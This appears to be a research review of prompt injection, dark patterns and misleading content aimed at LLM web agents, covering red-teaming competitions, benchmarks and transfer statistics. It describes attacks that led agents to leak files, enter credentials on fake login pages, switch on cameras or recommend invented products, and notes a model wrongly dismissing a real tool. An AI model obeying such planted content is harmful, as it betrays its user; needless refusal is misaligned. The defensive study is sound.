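# Whether language models share one weakness to hostile web content, and whether it is a limit of their reasoning

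## Web agents, hostile pages and the claim of a shared weakness

A web agent is a large language model connected to a web browser. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. With a browser, it can also do things like search a shop, fill in a form or book a flight. OpenAI has offered web agents as Operator and as part of its browser ChatGPT Atlas. Open-source projects such as Browser Use let anyone build one with a model of their choice.

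Other people control the pages that a web agent visits, and some of them have reason to mislead it. Adversarial content is anything on a page or in an interface meant to make an agent act, or believe something, against its user's interest. Researchers have fooled models from every major developer with such content, and some conclude that all current language models share one limit of reasoning. That conclusion combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

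### How a web agent works

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current page, chooses one action based on the page and the user's goal, and carries it out. It then observes the page again, which may have changed. Suppose a user asks for the best-reviewed water bottle in an online shop. On the first pass, the model receives the shop's front page and chooses the search box. On the next, it types a query, and some passes later it presses a button to add a bottle to the cart. The loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent can make no progress, or when it decides to stop.

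The model and the browser are connected only through a layer of ordinary software called the harness. Han (2026) describes *WebFovea*, an agent that came second in a 2026 competition on live websites. At every step, its harness sends the model the task, a description of the permitted actions and rules, the text of all the model's earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note on what the last action did. The model replies with a short thought and one action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness then has to interpret the reply correctly, perform the action and report the result.

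Web agents differ in how they present a page to the model. Some supply its code, either the HTML that developers write or the DOM, the tree of elements that the browser builds from it. Others supply the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page that browsers generate for screen readers and similar aids. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes it as the part of the DOM that matters for presenting the content. Written out as text, the accessibility tree is a list of numbered items. In an example from *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), taken from the administration page of an online shop, item 12 is a button named "All Store Views", which a model can press by giving its number. Other agents supply a screenshot, which preserves the layout a person would see but requires the model to locate the button in the picture and give its coordinates. Many agents combine these forms. In the experiments of *ANGLER*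 (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents, the input at each step contains the user's instruction, the page's address, the previous action, the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

The form in which an agent receives a page determines which attacks can reach it. An agent that reads only the page's code can't read a sentence inside an image, and invisible comments in the code don't appear in screenshots. An agent that receives both code and screenshots is exposed to both kinds of attack.

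Whatever form the page takes, the model receives it together with the user's request. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, examined the papers, documentation and available source code of popular agents. They found that the software always combines the page data, the user's objective and some formatting instructions into one prompt, the text to which the model responds. This seems hard to avoid, because a model cannot choose between two buttons without reading them, or find "the best-reviewed bottle" without the reviews. *MUZZLE* (2026), a system for testing such agents automatically, likewise describes them all as passing untrusted web content directly to the model that controls their actions.

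The harness can mark where the request ends and the page begins, but the marks are part of the same sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a visitor's input to a database so that the engine can never execute it as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it handles both instructions and data as a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which it predicts the next one. Much of the dispute is about how well models nevertheless learn to tell the sources of text apart, which is an empirical question.

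### Three kinds of adversarial content

Prompt injection is adversarial content that works as an instruction to the model. It is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads rather than from the user. In a mild example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to research apartments by certain criteria, and one landlord has written into a listing that an AI must pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. If the attack works, the user gets a poor recommendation.

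A dark pattern is an interface design that steers visitors to a choice they did not intend. It contains no instruction to the model, and companies devised such designs for people long before web agents existed. In a test shop built by Ersoy and colleagues, one dark pattern adds a warranty to the cart whenever a customer adds a product. An agent that checks out without removing the warranty has bought something nobody asked for. Across six agents and three models, agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average.

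Misleading information works by changing what the agent believes. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) uses two airline-ticket sellers to show how this differs from a hidden command. One offers a ticket for £100 and adds a command to ignore cheaper competitors. The other offers the ticket at the same price and promises to refund 90% of it after three days. The second offer contains no command, and the agent should take it if the promise is true. It is an attack only if the seller is lying, which the agent can't tell from the wording, so a filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch it.

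Schlichtkrull also tested 19 models on 60 cases in which a model had to decide whether a misleading document belonged in a summary for the user. Without any protection, the models let through between 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3% (three models, from Cohere and Google) of the documents. With a warning about the source's reliability, Claude Sonnet 4's figure dropped to 1.7%, while Google's Gemma 3 27B fell only from 96.7% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's errors, at least, seem to have come more from missing information than from an inability to reason about it.

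*Lazy Grounding* (2026) misled search agents with correct evidence about a closely related question, which the agents applied to the user's question without checking that the details matched. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) excluded instruction-level attacks from its experiments on research agents, so that any failure would lie in how the agents judged evidence. Both come closer to testing reasoning than experiments with planted commands do. A Google DeepMind taxonomy of traps for agents makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, it classes hidden instructions as attacks on perception, and emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding content as attacks on reasoning.

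In practice, the kinds of attack overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a plausible story. Its example is an email that looked like a routine meeting follow-up and claimed the assistant was already authorised to handle employee data. The email worked half the time in testing. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so. An experiment on "prompt injection" may therefore measure how readily a model obeys commands, how readily it believes false claims, or a mixture of the two.

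All three kinds differ from a jailbreak, which is a prompt from the user that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes them by attacker and victim. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. To resist a jailbreak, the model has to recognise that a request is harmful, but the request to open another web page is harmless in itself, so the model has to recognise that it came from someone with no authority to make it. NIST notes that attackers can also use jailbreak techniques inside a web page. Even so, a finding that jailbreaks carry over from one company's model to another's does not establish that hostile web pages do.

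### The claim in *Mind the Web*

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) states the shared-weakness view clearly. The researchers, at Ben-Gurion University, built a travel website about European cities where visitors could leave comments. Acting as the attacker, they posted text and image comments, then gave agents an innocent job such as summarising the page. The comments were written to look like help with the job, not as open orders to abandon it. For instance, a comment might say that the page was out of date and that a better version existed elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues call this task-aligned injection.

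They chose four agents with different kinds of access. Do Browser is an extension inside the user's own browser and inherits the accounts to which the user has logged in. Browser Use opens a fresh browser on the user's computer. OpenOperator runs on a remote machine in isolation, and OpenAI's Operator also runs remotely but can keep some information between sessions. The paper lists nine kinds of harm:

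- switching on the camera or microphone
- extracting personal information
- stealing login details
- sending out local files
- abandoning the task
- looping without end
- acting in the user's name
- visiting a site of the attacker's choice
- giving the user false content

The paper describes eight demonstrations in detail, each on one agent, and they cover seven of the nine. In one, Do Browser joined a video meeting with the camera on, reasoning that it would "get a better summary" there.

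Most of the evidence about different models comes from a separate check, in which Shapira and colleagues ran Browser Use with several models, of which they name OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that stopped the agent from working or sent it to another site succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials. Attacks that made it send out a file or post on social media succeeded in 80 to 100%. From this they infer that the attack exploits "fundamental limitations shared across current LLM architectures". Just before this, they describe the limitation as one of contextual reasoning, because the models correctly recognised that they were on a city guide but did not notice that it was odd for the guide to send them to an unrelated site.

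These success rates are high, and there are enough trials to rule out a fluke. The weakest result in the range, 16 successes in 20 trials, is compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 58 to 92%. But repeating the trials only makes each model's figure more precise and doesn't increase the number of models tested. The paper names two models in the cross-check, both from the same generation and tested inside a single agent. The wider demonstrations also used GPT-4.1 and a Claude model, but the paper doesn't give success rates that would allow a comparison between them.

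The simpler attacks worked on different models with identical text, which is real but narrow evidence of a shared weakness. The more complex ones occasionally had to be reworded for a particular model, and comments with a fake system or administrator label worked especially well on GPT-4o. When an attack is reworded for each model, its success shows that each model has a weakness, but not whether it is the same one.

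Operator fits the conclusion least well. OpenAI had trained its model specifically against such risks, and the agent asks for confirmation before sensitive steps. Shapira and colleagues got it to post an embarrassing comment, but found this much harder unless the user had told it to handle the job "end-to-end". Its vulnerability therefore depended on how the user phrased the task, and its safeguards made some difference even though they didn't always work.

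### Five claims inside one

The step from these results to a limit shared by all models involves at least five claims:

1. Every model is susceptible to adversarial content of some kind.
2. The same attacks work across model families more often than chance would produce. (A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a lineage and a training recipe, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.)
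3. A property common to the models explains this.
4. That property is a limit of reasoning.
5. It persists as models improve.

None of the first four claims guarantees the next. Claim 1 could hold while claim 2 fails, just as every lock on a street could be pickable though no single key opens two of them. High success rates can hide the difference. If an attack method succeeds in 90% of cases on each of two models, and its failures are unrelated, it will still succeed on both in 81% of cases. Supporting claim 2 therefore requires a comparison with chance, which *Mind the Web* does not make. Supporting claim 3 requires comparing models that have the suspected property with models that lack it, and comparing two mainstream chatbots' models does not do this.

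Claim 5 could mean that some attack will always get through or, more strongly, that better models are no harder to fool. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) supports the weaker reading, reporting OpenAI's view that some of these methods are probably here to stay. David C also doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. But OpenAI says that, in its experience, models became less likely to obey a bare instruction in a web page as they grew smarter, and attackers moved on to more elaborate stories. This contradicts the stronger reading for the crudest attacks.

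### Rival explanations

If claims 1 and 2 are both true, a limit of reasoning is one of several possible common causes, and the phrase "shared across current LLM architectures" suggests a different one. On that account, models fail because they read everything as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream enforces a boundary between the user's words and a stranger's. Even a model that reasoned perfectly well could fail if it had no reliable sign of who was speaking. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also favours a structural cause. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the layer where agents use tools to "principal trust inversion", where the principal is the party the agent is supposed to act for. However, one person classified the attacks and no second reader checked the results, so the uniformity may partly reflect the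 classification scheme.

Training data could produce the same pattern. If developers train on much the same text, their models may pick up the same habits, such as trusting official-looking notices. Shapira and colleagues allow for this when they propose, as one defence, letting several models vote on each action. They warn that voting may help less if all the models share "common vulnerabilities or training biases".

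Developers also use alignment, a later stage of training, to teach a model to be helpful and to follow instructions. A model that has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear will follow an attacker's too. OpenAI attributes the early successes of prompt injection to models having no experience of a hostile environment in training. If that is right, the developers made the same omission and can correct it. Models will probably remain somewhat credulous after any correction, since an agent that refused to believe anything it read could not do research. Schlichtkrull makes this point in defence of persuadable models, arguing that they need to recognise what should not persuade them.

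Agent design is easy to overlook because a fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model. An early version of Han's agent kept clicking on empty space because a scale mismatch put every click at three quarters of the intended coordinates. The model's own coordinates were accurate to within a few pixels. On 24 paired tasks, a version with the mismatch corrected raised successes from 8 to 20, though it also included other changes. Over four submissions using the same model, the competition score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100.

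Han's pages were not hostile, but Jiang and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit the harness too. A model takes seconds to decide, and in that time a page can move a different button to the spot the agent is about to click. They found this flaw to be widespread among the ten open-source agents they tested. The attack doesn't require prompt injection. It exploits the delay between looking and clicking, so even a model that reasoned flawlessly about the page it had seen would press the wrong button.

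Finally, the agreement between models may come from the test. An open-ended task such as "summarise this page" can lead the agent to treat every comment as relevant, and leaves it free to plan extra steps. A researcher who revises an attack until it works, as a real attacker would, will tend to get high success rates on every model. Differences between models are also hard to see when all the rates lie between 80 and 100%. A harder test, with the same fixed attacks for every model, might separate two models that look alike on the travel site.

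## Every tested model can be fooled, but at very different rates

One successful attack on each model is enough to support the claim that every model is susceptible to some adversarial content, but it doesn't show that models fail equally often or for the same reason. If one attack in three succeeds against one model and one in two hundred succeeds against another, both are susceptible, but the difference would matter to anyone choosing an assistant to read strangers' web pages.

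### The Agent Red Teaming competition

The largest body of evidence for the first claim comes from a public competition to break AI agents, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan AI, a security company, held it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from several of the developers whose models were under attack. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They faced 22 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, without knowing which model was which.

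The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. Each gave the model a job, simulated tools and rules, and gave the participant a forbidden outcome to bring about. In one scenario, the model was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to extract someone else's record. In another, it sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and the participant had to get it to charge $350. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

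Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded. All 22 models broke their rules repeatedly, across all the target behaviours. This leaves little doubt that the models of spring 2025 could be fooled.

Success rates varied considerably with the route of attack. Direct attacks, which participants typed to the agent as its user, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1%. The gap appears in each of the three categories where participants used both routes, so it does not come from combining easy and hard goals. The direct and indirect rates were 7.8% and 29.8% for leaks of confidential information, 4.8% and 15.9% for prohibited content, and 4.2% and 36.8% for prohibited actions. The comparison was not controlled, since participants decided what to write and where to spend their effort. Web agents mostly face indirect attacks, so the 5.7% rate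 is of little use for judging their risk.

These percentages are per session, and one session could contain many attempts. Across both routes, 12.7% of sessions ended in a violation, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Comparing one study's rate per session with another's rate per attempt can make models look different when they are not.

The organisers built a benchmark, also called Agent Red Teaming, from the successful attacks. They chose up to five good attacks for each pairing of a behaviour and a model, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models, and within 10 to 100 attacks nearly all the models had failed on most behaviours. These high rates are less surprising because many of the attacks had already worked on the models being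 tested. That does not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part in the competition, but they were vulnerable too.

The organisers also tried the attacks found on each model against all the others, and report three patterns:

- Attacks that had beaten a robust model tended to beat weaker ones too.
- Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses.
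- Some models, among them o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, fell for borrowed attacks far more often than others.

They take the amount of transfer to suggest "underlying shared vulnerabilities". The first and last patterns don't need that explanation. A model fooled by most attacks will be fooled by most attacks found on other models, and an attack good enough to beat a strong model should usually beat a weak one. The similarity within families is more informative. A single cause common to all models doesn't easily explain it, because it suggests that part of the weakness comes from something that models in the same family share more than unrelated models do, such as a training recipe.

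Some attacks did work across model families with almost no rewording. One template the organisers describe, which has a slot for the attacker's request, produced violations in 58%, 50% and 45% of the behaviours on three Gemini models, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Even with nearly identical wording, the attack succeeded almost twice as often on the most susceptible of these models as on the two least susceptible.

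### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker on the web rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, another public competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against the best model to 8.5% against the worst. At p = 0.5%, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and needs 139 attempts to pass 50%. At p = 8.5%, passing 50% takes only eight attempts.

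The formula also shows how a test can make unequal models look equal. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 99.4% chance of beating a model with p = 5% and would almost certainly beat one with p = 50%. A benchmark that reports only the result after 100 attempts would therefore give the two models nearly the same score, even though a single attempt is ten times as likely to succeed against the second. This effect partly explains the near-100% results of the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where the models' rates ranged from 20% to 60% after one attempt but were close together by the tenth.

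Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one, which raises the chance of success over time. But attempts against the same target share whatever makes that target hard, which lowers the chance that repeated attempts succeed compared with what the formula predicts. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts success in 99.4% of scenarios after 100 attempts, while the true figure is 10%.

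Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, shows the second effect. On a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% after a hundred, far above it. Some of the cases must therefore be much harder than others. This means a single-attempt rate can't be extrapolated to a persistent attacker, and a 63% success rate after a hundred attempts doesn't imply that attacks would soon succeed in the remaining 37% of cases.

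### A model with no recorded failures

The competition let participants tailor their attacks, whereas Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models the same fixed attacks. In their test, SearchGEO, a search agent answers 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program between the agent and the search engine replaces the first result, or the first three, with fabricated ones promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeds if the agent's final answer recommends that product or service.

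Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the attack on each question. Two hid text in a page's code, one as a command to the agent and the other as a factual claim. A third put the claim in the search snippet but not on the page. The other three used no hidden text. One presented a page from a made-up institution, another presented three apparently independent sources that agreed, and the last presented a chain in which a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both. The table shows results for four versions, and its last column covers all six.

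| Model | Hidden command | Made-up institution | Agreeing sources | Citation chain | All six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
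| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 0.3% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The overall rates range from zero to 31.4%, and they differ even within one family, with two Claude models 12.5 points apart. Hidden commands almost never worked, which agrees with OpenAI's account that newer models have largely stopped obeying bare instructions in web pages. The same models were much easier to mislead with fabricated evidence. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of agreeing sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. One source misled the model in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%, whereas repeating a single source made no difference. The model was responding to apparent corroboration, which is sensible when the sources are honest.

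Models also differ in which attacks fool them. The agreeing sources fooled Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 44 cases and the citation chain fooled it in 13, while Gemini 3 Flash was highly susceptible to both. Chen and colleagues note that the agreeing sources worked better than the chain on Gemini 3 Flash, the reverse of the pattern for Kimi K2.6, but that difference is 32 cases against 29 and could easily be chance.

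Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no attack fooled, is an apparent exception, but the test was too small to rule out a low success rate. Chen and colleagues ran 308 cases per model, of which 264 were attacks and 44 were clean searches for comparison. If each attack independently succeeded with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^264. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.1%, so any rate below that is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. (Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick approximation.) At a true rate of 1.1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

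The real bound is probably looser. The 264 attacks cover 44 questions, six times each, and a model that resists one attack on a question may well resist the others. If all six always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 44 trials, and the bound would rise to about 6.6%. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fabricated pages, and nobody revised them in response to Sonnet's answers. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the test with pages that Claude had rewritten and saw the same pattern, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model's writing style. It may not hold against a determined human attacker.

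Counting only recommendations also misses some of the attacks' influence. On average across all 13 models, 15% of the citation-chain attacks that failed still moved the answer substantially towards the attacker's claim.

Chen and colleagues found that three of the more robust models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged results as possibly coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, 1.4 times per case on average, and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.1%, searched 4.9 times per case and so brought in more outside material.

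In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten high-stakes situations. The search results promoted a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had failed in only 0.8% of the main test, recommended the invented skill all ten times and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to recommend it all ten times. But with clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills, which are real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten clean cases properly. Across all 18 attacks, which covered OpenClaw and two other assistants, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 inventions, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

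Ten cases is a small sample, and Claude's excessive suspicion seems to have been specific to OpenClaw, since it wrongly rejected nothing in three clean tests on another assistant and eight on ordinary developer tools. GPT-5.4-mini's collapse is harder to dismiss. If it had been resisting by relying on prior knowledge, we would expect it to fail on subjects it knew little about, such as a new add-on for a new assistant. Its 0.8% would then reflect how familiar the questions were as much as how well it judged sources. This explanation is inferred from search counts, and nobody has yet tested it by varying how much the model knows about a subject.

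### Figures from the developers

Many of the results above concern models that their developers have since replaced. The newer figures come mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside a model, and suggest steady improvement. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, whose results it extends to Claude Fable 5, had the best score yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was its most robust model at the time on the external Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Anthropic also says that when Claude Opus 5 works as an agent, in coding, computer use or browsing, its largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 are in resisting prompt injection.

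Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) shows the model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. It also says that Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. So resistance to prompt injection can improve while refusal of harmful requests declines. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

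According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser test, they succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 scenarios, which, by the same calculation as before, is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% of such scenarios. That zero may not hold in other set-ups, since outsiders sometimes succeeded against Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test.

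The results for the two Opus models in the 15-attempt test can be compared with each other. So can those for Opus 4.5 and its rivals on the earlier Gray Swan benchmark, where The Decoder reports attack success rates of up to 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5's 63% is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the tests differ and the first allowed a hundred attempts while the second allowed fifteen. OpenAI compares Astra only with its own previous model, so its statement can't be used to rank Astra against Claude.

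Developers also differ in which injection results they publish. According to a mid-2026 comparison by the trade publication VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 on four kinds of agent, with attack success rates at several numbers of attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on connectors to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Developers may have trained their models against known attacks, so a good score on a fixed list is weaker evidence than the same score against an attacker who adapts.

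The cards indicate that later models from the same developer resist attacks better than earlier ones on the same tests. They don't establish whether the remaining differences between companies come from the models, the tests or the software around the models.

### How much of the rate belongs to the agent

An attack's success rate against the same model can vary greatly with the agent the model runs in. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks had a success rate of zero in 200 attempts when the model worked as a coding agent. When it operated a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

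Safeguards had a larger effect in Anthropic's browser extension. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic measured the share of all attacks that worked. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% worked without the company's improved safeguards and 1.4% worked with them. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 13.8% and 2.0%. The older model with safeguards was safer than the newer one without them, so comparing finished products could rank the underlying models in the wrong order.

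The same agent software can also protect one model and make another easier to fool. Chen and colleagues tested three models in OpenClaw's default software as well as in their standard set-up. With OpenClaw, the attacks' overall success rate fell from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 13.6% for MiniMax-M2.7, but rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. For the made-up institution, the rate rose by 31.8 points for Gemini and fell by about ten for the other two. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A simple instruction to check sources and watch for injected text was more dependable, reducing the rate by between 7 and 11 points for all three models, though it didn't fully stop the attacks on any of them.

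Separating the model's influence from the agent's requires varying each while holding the other fixed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoginTrap*. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that presented login as necessary to continue. The login button led to a false login page that the attacker controlled. The agents had 1,175 ordinary tasks, none chosen by the attacker, and some invented personal details that they could type into forms. An attack succeeded if the agent entered those details on the false login page.

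The first experiment tested the Browser Use agent with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and gave away the details in 86%. The second experiment tested GPT-4o with three agents, Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The click rate ranged from 84% to 94%, and the attack's success rate from 68% to 89%.

Neither change made much difference to whether the agent was fooled, so this weakness isn't specific to one model or one piece of software. The choice of agent did make a 21-point difference to how often the attack ran to completion, which Guo and colleagues attribute mostly to execution. LiteWebAgent first describes an action in words and then looks for the matching element on the page, which gives it more chances to click the wrong one. Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking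 progress, which may make it better at completing the login once it has accepted it as part of the task. Among the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the form more reliably than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, which more often clicked the button and then left the form half-finished, stopped early or returned to the original task.

Guo and colleagues also report that every one of the 80 pages worked at least once within nine attempts, on all four models. This adds little to the 86%, because even if each attempt had worked only half the time, independent attempts would still have broken all 80 pages with a probability of about 85%. The more interesting result is that the pop-up texts worked at least as well on models from Google and Anthropic as on GPT-4o, even though Guo and colleagues had used GPT-4o to screen the texts and selected them to influence it. However, none of the four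 models was among the newest when the work appeared, and a request to log in is often legitimate. The experiment doesn't show how a model like Opus 5 would respond.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how building a cautious model into an agent could weaken its caution. Using the open-source platform OpenHands, they added the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o step by step, and at each step they made ten harmful requests, three times each. The requests came from the user, so the experiment concerns misuse rather than hostile pages, but it holds the model constant, which few other studies do.

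| Set-up | Responses out of 30 without a refusal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot | 0 |
| With the user's goal also placed in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 2 |
| And with actions chosen one step at a time | 8 |
| And with page contents and a record of past actions, as in a complete web agent | 14 |

The agent completed the harmful task in ten of those last 14 cases. Chiang and colleagues propose that safety training mostly covers ordinary conversations, where the user's request isn't in the system prompt. They also suggest that an agent choosing one click at a time can fail to recognize the combined effect of its clicks. A list of permitted actions made a difference only when the goal was also in the system prompt.

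With 30 responses per row, the difference between the chatbot and the full agent is clear, but the effect of each individual step is not. A change from zero to two could easily be chance, and the three repetitions of a request are not really separate evidence. The chatbot's zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The experiment shows that the agent's design matters, but gives only a rough idea of which parts matter most.

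The last comparison by Chiang and colleagues makes attack success rates harder to interpret. When they moved the complete agent from imitation websites to real ones, refusals fell from 16 in 30 to 3, but completed harmful tasks also fell, from 10 to 1, because the real pages were too complicated for the agent. Similarly, the most reliable form-fillers tested by Guo and colleagues leaked the most. Attacks on weak agents may therefore fail partly because the agents are clumsy, and this protection will disappear as agents improve.

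## How to measure whether an attack transfers

An attack transfers when it succeeds on one model, called the source model, and then succeeds unchanged on another, called the target model. The transfer rate is the share of the attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target. For models A and B,

transfer rate from A to B = (attacks that fool both) ÷ (attacks that fool A).

A measure of transfer should count only attacks that worked on the source model. This matters most when a program tunes an attack to one model, because the tuning can fail. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tuned attacks on a small Qwen model, tried them on seven others, and kept only the cases in which the tuning had worked.

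A transfer rate means little without the target's overall failure rate. If 43% of all the attacks in a test work on a model, we would expect about 43% of the attacks that worked on another model to work on it too, even if the two models had nothing in common. Only the excess over 43% is evidence of a shared weakness.

### Results that look like transfer

Similar failure rates don't show that attacks transfer from one model to another. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections on 19 models acting as command-line agents. The attacks succeeded in 8.4% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano and 8.4% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two models may have fallen for the same attacks or for entirely different ones.

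The share of cases on which two models have the same outcome is a weak measure of whether an attack transfers. Two models that each fail independently on a random 5% of cases will agree on about 90% of all cases, because both usually resist. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, finds that raw overlap of this kind "mostly restates accuracy".

Two models can also fail on the same cases because some attacks are more likely to work on any model. Suppose that half of 100 hostile pages hide the attack where no agent ever looks, and that each of two models independently falls for 40% of the attacks on the other half. Each model then fails on 20 pages. If those failures were spread randomly over all 100 pages, we would expect the models to share 4 of them. In this example we would expect them to share about 8, only because neither model sees the hidden attacks.

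Finally, an attacker who beats one model with a fake official notice will probably try the same idea on the next, rewording it until it works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, warn that its participants could do this, which may inflate measured transfer. A test of transfer therefore has to use the same attack text on every model.

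### The TRAP benchmark

TRAP, a benchmark for web agents, keeps its texts fixed. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) used working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. They wrote 18 ordinary tasks, three per site, such as finding a new deadline in an email. They placed one of 35 persuasive texts, with a button or a link, in a field that an outsider could fill in, such as a review or an event's address. Each text combines one of seven principles for persuading people, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques aimed at language models, such as supplying ready-made reasoning steps. Pairing every text with every task gives 630 cases.

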